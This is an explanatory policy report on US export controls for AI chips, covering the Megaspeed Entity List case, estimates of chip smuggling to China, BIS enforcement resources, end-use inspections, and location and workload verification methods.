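On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for everything subject to the EAR. The notice cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that it doesn't say they diverted any. The listing standard doesn't require BIS to prove diversion. Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026) reports that investigations in Singapore and the United States were continuing at the time.

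Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it conducted "lawful business" and that Alice Huang left in August 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

### Jensen Huang and the congressional inquiry

The Export Administration Regulations continue to apply to a controlled AI chip after its first sale. Shipping the chip from one foreign country to another is generally a reexport, and changing its end use or end user within the same foreign country is an in-country transfer. Either may require a license, depending on the chip, destination, end user and end use. General Prohibition Ten also bars people from selling, transferring, financing or servicing an item subject to the regulations if they know that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. A reseller can therefore break the rules even if the original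 export was lawful.

House lawmakers questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned him in public two days later. He told the senators, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had publicly acknowledged the smuggling, which he had long denied.

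He testified, however, that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, but was still investigating whether the company or its affiliates had. He said that Megaspeed had obstructed some of Nvidia's inspections, and that Nvidia got the impression "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on the no-sell list. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Teter had given contradictory testimony the day before.

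Jensen Huang also said that Nvidia had complied with all export controls and never knowingly diverted chips. He denied giving Alice Huang sensitive information and said he did not believe she was a spy, but conceded that he hadn't told the board or the government about the relationship.

Congress is also examining how the government handled the case. Bloomberg reported that Teter called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, in late summer 2025 to ask whether the agency had a role in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. House Democrats have asked Commerce whether Nvidia contacted investigators and whether anyone stopped the inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The joint statement does not accuse Nvidia or any Commerce official of wrongdoing.

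At the hearing, committee chairman Tim Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all related documents (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senators may subpoena Nvidia's directors, and the committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

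### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers combine court cases, press reports, online advertisements and trade statistics.

In a June 2025 working paper published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025). The range comes from a probabilistic model, which turns uncertain inputs into a spread of possible totals.

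CNAS (2025) also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers gave their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and listings of separate cards about 400. The total implied about 100,000 H100s for sale in December 2024, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. The true number could be lower, because sellers can advertise chips they don't have and two sellers can advertise the same ones, or higher, because many deals never appear on a public website.

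*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, gives a higher figure for a longer period. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI found evidence for nearly 300,000 in indictments and investigative reporting, and assumes that much smuggling goes undetected.

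Epoch's minimum is therefore close to the count from known cases alone. The true number could be even lower, because the known cases include chips that are missing but not known to have been smuggled, and charges that no court has tested. At an assumed $35,000 per chip, the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro indictment would buy about 70,000 chips, so the outcome of one trial could noticeably change the total.

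| Estimate | Period | Unit | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | About 140,000 |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 660,000 |

The two estimates conflict less than they seem to. Epoch covers more time, including 2025, when the largest alleged diversions took place, and could use indictments that CNAS had not seen. It also measures computing power in H100-equivalents rather than counting chips. A B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H100, so 660,000 H100-equivalents could be as few as 290,000 B200s.

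China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, the full $3.2 billion gap would be roughly 80,000 to 107,000 chips on one route. But trading partners' statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as Malaysia recording a shipment as going to Hong Kong while China records it as coming from Malaysia. The gap supports the other evidence but wouldn't prove much alone.

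### Whether diversion is marginal

Nvidia long maintained that smugglers were not taking its best chips to China. It has also argued that building a data center from smuggled chips makes little sense, because Nvidia won't service them.

Nvidia's chief executive has now abandoned the first claim. A more defensible claim is that smuggling is small compared with Nvidia's business. King estimates that chipmakers sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 through 2025. Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips is about 3 percent of that total, and its maximum is about 8 percent. A company could lose track of that many chips without its sales figures looking unusual.

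But the controls are meant to limit China's computing power, and diversion is large compared with that power. Epoch's median estimate would be about a third of China's total. It is also around seven times the number of H200s that Nvidia probably sold to China under license in the quarter ending in October 2026. Even Epoch's figure for documented cases is roughly a quarter of what China got from legal purchases and its own factories combined.

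The argument about servicing is somewhat persuasive, since large clusters break down often. But Chinese buyers sent more than $50 million to Hsu's scheme, which suggests they expected to get the chips working. Diversion is probably a major source of China's computing power, though the evidence doesn't show whether it is closer to a tenth of the total or a half.

### Warning signs and the duty to ask

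BIS expects sellers to catch much of this themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued on 13 May 2025, lists 11 red flags, including these:

| What the seller sees | What it may indicate |
|---|---|
| The customer first bought advanced chips after October 2022, or bought many more after that date | It is buying for someone whom the controls cut off |
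| The customer has almost no presence online, or ordered a large quantity to a home address | It is a shell company |
| Nobody will say where the servers will be installed, or who the ultimate parent is | The destination or the owner requires a license |
| The final recipient is a freight company or a mail center | Someone else will use the chips |
| The data center can't confirm that it has enough power, cooling or space | The chips will go elsewhere |
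| A cloud provider can't confirm that its users are not headquartered in China | It is serving restricted companies |

BIS tells sellers to check when a new customer was founded and who owns it, and to get a signed statement naming the end user and end use. The data center should confirm in writing that it can run the equipment. BIS also recommends visiting the site or hiring an independent auditor.

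A red flag isn't proof of a violation. Many honest cloud companies were founded after October 2022, and a new company may have a poor website. But a seller that can't find an innocent explanation should not ship without asking BIS.

The EAR defines knowledge broadly, so a seller that skips these checks may lose the defense that it didn't know, and the guidance forbids companies to "self-blind" to avoid a license requirement. A government warning makes ignorance even harder to claim. For example, after Commerce asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records in May 2025, Nvidia could not reasonably have treated another Megaspeed order as routine. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator is demanding Commerce's letters to Nvidia about Megaspeed, which would show what Nvidia knew and when.

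At the December hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked Jensen Huang whether Huang's relationship with an executive whose company was buying billions of dollars' worth of chips had raised any red flags. Huang replied, "No red flags." The more important legal question is what Nvidia knew about where the chips were going, and the obstructed inspections are better evidence of that than the relationship.

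### Penalties and BIS's resources

A person who willfully violates the Export Control Reform Act faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. Smuggling goods out of the United States carries up to 10 years in prison. BIS can also impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction and bar a company from US exports.

The largest recent civil penalties have been for exports other than AI chips. Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay $252 million for exporting chip-making equipment to a company on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls this the statutory maximum, which implies that the equipment was worth about $126 million. Cadence paid $95 million over chip design software. A company can face a large penalty without being a smuggler. Bosch settled for $36 million over electronics and software that reached a company on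 the list, and the Bureau said Bosch could have avoided its violations by being more vigilant.

BIS reports that civil and criminal penalties in its cases rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Much of the increase came from a few cases, and Cadence alone accounts for almost nine-tenths of the $108 million in civil penalties. The number of prosecutions is more informative for AI chips. By mid-November 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations.

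Fines work best against companies with assets in the United States. A trading company in Kuala Lumpur can close before BIS finds it, so the agency depends on inspections and foreign police. In fiscal year 2025, BIS completed 1,840 checks on buyers and shipments in 73 countries, but these covered many kinds of goods, including aircraft parts and laboratory equipment.

Kessler told a House committee in July that enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that officials had more leads than they could handle (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The enforcement unit had 299 positions, 25 officials stationed overseas and a budget of $122 million. Megaspeed reportedly imported GB300s worth more than six times that budget in one month. The administration asked Congress for $301 million for the 2027 fiscal year, enough for 669 positions and 65 officials abroad.

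Lutnick argued in April that fines would cover the cost of the extra agents, Roll Call (2026) reports. That is plausible given the 2025 total, but relying on fines could encourage BIS to pursue large American companies that can pay rather than foreign middlemen who can't. Money may not be the only constraint. BIS grew from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024, and GAO found that it still had no long-term plan for its staffing needs.

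## Checking where chips are and who uses them

A seller can check a chip's specifications before shipping it, but can't know then whether the buyer will resell the chip next year or rent it to a company in Beijing. Enforcing the rules on resale and end use therefore depends on what BIS and the seller can learn after delivery.

### Inspections by officials abroad

BIS calls its inspections end-use checks. In a pre-license check, officials confirm before shipment that the buyer is genuine. In a post-shipment verification, they check whether the buyer is following the license and the rules. According to the Commerce Department's inspector general (OIG, 2026), BIS specialists study shipping records, license records and intelligence reports to find risky shipments, then notify an export control officer, who makes the visit.

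American officials can't inspect a company in another country unless the host government allows it. In China, the Commerce Ministry arranges visits and sends its own staff along. Under a policy adopted in October 2022, BIS can penalize a company whose government prevents a check, even if the company wanted the inspection. After 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which rules out license exceptions. After another 60 days, it can move the company to the Entity List.

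BIS makes few end-use checks for the amount of trade it oversees. It made just over 1,400 in fiscal year 2024 and had only 11 export control officers stationed abroad as of 2025, according to a bill in the U.S. House. BIS processed more than 45,000 license applications in 2024, or about 32 for every check, and most exports don't need an application. Other Commerce employees make some of the checks. In a review of firearms exports, GAO found that BIS had given these employees no guidance and so couldn't be sure they were qualified and impartial. A 2025 law requires BIS to report to Congress every year on its end-use checks, according to Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025).

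Even a short inspection can reveal missing chips if the inspector chooses which ones to check at random. Suppose a data center should have 1,000 chips but has sent 100 to China. An inspector who asks to see 20 serial numbers has about an 88 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9^20). But the inspector needs a list of the chips that should be there. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, note that BIS's records show how many chips a company has received over time, not what is on site now. The EAR's general recordkeeping rule doesn't require inventory logs.

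Inspectors also have to recognize fakes. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly put manufacturer's labels and serial numbers on dummy servers, and one of them posed as an assistant from the data center's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone who shows them around, confirm that the equipment runs, and look for tampered labels. A stronger test is to switch a chip on and verify its identity using the secret key stored inside.

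They also suggest cheaper methods. An auditor could direct an employee around the data center over live video, giving unexpected instructions to make the feed harder to fake with AI. BIS could also pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Operators already know how to swap out chips because some need replacing each year (about 0.45 percent in one study of 1,056 A100s and H100s). But BIS would have to build a registry of chips and their owners, and embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

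BIS can also require reports as a condition of a license. For example, exporters of H200s to China must list certain remote users. A report contains only what the company knows and chooses to disclose. Reports are useful mainly because BIS can compare them with other records and because filing a false one is itself a violation.

### The validated end-user program for data centers

In October 2024, BIS offered data center operators fewer licenses in return for more scrutiny. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) adapted an older program that served trusted companies in China and India. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that an approved operator could receive chips for named data centers under one general authorization, instead of suppliers needing many individual licenses. The program was open to operators in countries for which AI chips needed a license, except D:5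 countries. BIS expected about ten applications.

An operator had to give BIS a list of its current and potential customers, unless the law prevented it, and describe any dealings with organizations on US restricted-party lists. It also had to explain how it protected its buildings and network and vetted its staff, and agree to inspections by US officials. The reviewing agencies considered whether the host government had given assurances about safe use of the chips. BIS would then tailor conditions to each operator. One example BIS gave was a promise not to supply computing power above set thresholds to "entities or countries of concern". BIS applied this idea much more widely in November 2026.

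The AI Diffusion Rule split the program in two. Companies from partner countries could apply for "universal" status, which covered data centers in many countries. Other companies could apply for "national" status, which covered one country and required an arrangement between its government and the United States. BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* set much more detailed terms:

| Subject | October 2024 | Added in January 2025 |
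|---|---|---|
| Security | A plan for protecting the site, network and staff | Yearly certification to a US government standard for sensitive cloud systems; no windows in server areas; guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response |
| Ownership and suppliers | Disclosure of dealings with restricted parties | Disclosure of nearly every stake held by a company from a D:5 country or Macau; no reliance on advanced chips from such companies |
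| Use | No prohibited end uses under part 744 | No training of the most advanced closed models outside partner countries without permission |
| Reports every six months | Chip inventory, customers and how they used the chips | A count for each site, with chips lost, broken, moved or resold |

Partner-country operators with universal status, other than American ones, could put no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the partner countries, and no more than 7 percent in any single non-partner country. American operators had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Operators with national status also had to verify that their chips had stayed in the approved country. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* notes that BIS named location checks based on signal delays as one way to do this.

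The program ended in November 2026, so operators that would have used it again need ordinary licenses. BIS can still add the program's terms to a license as conditions. But the program was the only part of the EAR that required data centers to keep the inventory logs inspectors need, so BIS now has to ask for those logs case by case.

### Chips for the United Arab Emirates

Exports of advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates have required a US license since 2023. The US government was wary of G42, the country's main AI company, because of its past ties to Chinese suppliers. In 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the two companies signed an assurance agreement, developed with the US and Emirati governments, on security and who could use the technology.

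That December, Axios reported that the United States had approved exports of chips to a data center that Microsoft would run in the Emirates. The license required Microsoft to keep out people from countries under US arms embargoes and people on the Entity List. The ban covered anyone physically in China, the Chinese government, and anyone working for an organization headquartered in China. These conditions went further than a promise not to resell the chips, and Microsoft, an American company that BIS can easily penalize, was responsible for meeting them.

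In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved direct sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. Each may buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Commerce said both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but did not publish them. The law keeps most license information confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the conditions match those imposed on Microsoft or how often anyone checks compliance. G42 has since announced its own "assurance" framework, which Avellar and Grunewald describe as an attempt to make the use of computing power more transparent.

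### Timing a chip's reply

Inspections are occasional, but a chip connected to a network can report its location much more often. Satellite positioning, which phones use, is a poor way to determine that location. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* says that equipment costing about $200 can fake a GPS signal, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that real signals are too weak to get through data center walls.

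IAPS favors timing instead. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay limits how far away it can be, because light in optical fiber covers only about 200 km per millisecond:

maximum distance (km) = round-trip time (ms) ÷ 2 × 200

A round trip of 10 ms therefore places the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark. Suppose a landmark in Singapore tests a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. If the reply takes 8 ms, the chip is at most 800 km away. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 ms.

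A slow reply proves much less. If the chip in Kuala Lumpur takes 30 ms to reply because of a roundabout connection, it could be anywhere within 3,000 km, which includes Shenzhen. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that an operator trying to cheat can add delay but can't make a signal arrive faster than physics allows. The remedy is to have landmarks close to the chips. In the paper's tests, the method located a B200 to within 79 km where landmarks were dense, and a V100, an older chip, to within 298 km where they were sparse.

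Smugglers have other ways around it. If officials judge distance by ordinary internet delays, which are well above the physical minimum, a chip on a fast private fiber line can look closer than it is. Radio signals also travel about 50 percent faster than light in fiber. Officials can allow for both by assuming signals travel 300 km per millisecond, which puts the chip with the 8 ms reply within 1,200 km, still well short of Hainan. This doesn't help if someone takes control of a landmark or copies the chip's secret key, because a computer in Malaysia could then answer for a chip in China.

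A chip can't respond to a location check while it is packed in a box or aboard a ship, and a smuggler can keep it off the network. A missing response doesn't show where the chip is, but it gives investigators a reason to look for it. *Tracking AI Chips*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends combining timing-based location checks with physical inspections. It predicts that location checks will produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but says their shortcomings have received too little attention.

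For the newer rules, the largest shortcoming of location checks is that they don't show who is using a chip or for what. A B200 in Johor would pass every location check even if a developer in Beijing were training a model on it remotely.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia announced its own location software in December 2025 and said it contained no "kill switch", according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025). The software estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Converge Digest reports that the finished product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, is free, and also monitors the health and integrity of chips.

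Customers could choose whether to use it. On 30 November 2026, a week after BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The software covers more than 100,000 data center chips, a small fraction of the millions Nvidia has sold. The announced requirement doesn't apply to trading companies or other buyers that aren't neoclouds.

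It also leaves Nvidia to check its own customers. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia's miscount of Megaspeed's chips supports that recommendation.

The Chip Security Act would give Commerce a year from the Act's passage to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to show reliably, as far as practicable, whether the chips have been diverted. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes this requirement from the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The mechanism could be periodic audits at the customer's site rather than hardware. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists statements by companies and timing checks as other options. Commerce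 would choose, so the law could lead to worldwide tracking or to little more than extra paperwork.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so a dishonest operator could have time to prepare. That is a fair reading of the text, although Commerce's regulations could still require audits at short notice.

The Chip Security Act is in this year's defense bill, which was due to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December 2026 and then to final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

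### Objections to tracking

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do the tracking. Nvidia is now making similar software compulsory for some customers, which makes the industry's objection hard to maintain, though it applies better to catching determined cheats than to tracking cooperative owners.

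Security is a more serious concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory location features would give attackers a new way into the systems that run on the chips. *The Chip Security Act*, from the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the bill's text can't be read as requiring a kill switch or "geofencing", which would stop a chip from working outside a set area. This answers the fear of remote shutdown, but any new code that communicates with an outside server can still have flaws. The risk is probably modest for a timing check, because the chip only has to sign a number and doesn't reveal the customer's data.

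Foreign buyers may not believe such assurances. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20 and cited American calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence. Vietnam Star reports that Chinese officials have also warned Nvidia not to add tracking features. China has a commercial reason to encourage distrust of American chips, but a ministry in Indonesia or Saudi Arabia might share the worry and buy from Huawei instead.

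IAPS argues the opposite, that tracking could help exports, because the United States has less need to restrict whole countries if officials can verify where chips are. For example, a hosting firm in Jakarta that proved its chips had not been moved could ask for easier terms than Indonesia now gets. The bill doesn't require BIS to grant them.

The direct cost looks manageable. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. The highest annual figure is about the price of 420 H200s at $30,000 each. Following up false alarms could be a bigger burden, because BIS already has more leads than its agents can handle.

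### Identifying the customer and the work

For the November 2026 rule on data centers, the most useful evidence is in an operator's business records. They show who paid, which chips each customer could use, and for how long. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors use such records to work out how much computing each customer received:

operations = peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds × number of chips

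A customer that runs 758 H100s at 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed for 30 days performs about 1.6 × 10^24 operations. The November rule's threshold is simpler to audit because it doesn't depend on how heavily the chips are used. Auditors would still need to find out who is behind each customer, and Avellar and Grunewald warn that incomplete databases can miss complex ownership structures. They also say providers would have to share information to catch a customer that splits its work among them. BIS has no system for accrediting such auditors.

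Records can't show whether a tenant is training a model or running one. Researchers are trying to learn that from the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single H200 with a probe that took 10 million readings a second. They recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Their classifier distinguished training, running a model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy from power draw alone, even for models that weren't in its training data. Training was easiest to recognize when the chip updated the model's weights.

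At a 3 percent error rate, reading each chip once in a 5,000-chip data center would produce about 150 mistakes, though repeated readings should remove many of them. A tenant can also disguise its work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests detection on 93 training programs, 59 of them disguised as something else. It uses measurements that Nvidia chips already report, so an operator wouldn't need special probes, and collecting them doesn't slow the chips down.

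None of these categories matches the November rule's exception for commercial recommender systems. A power reading that correctly identifies training doesn't show what kind of model the tenant is training.
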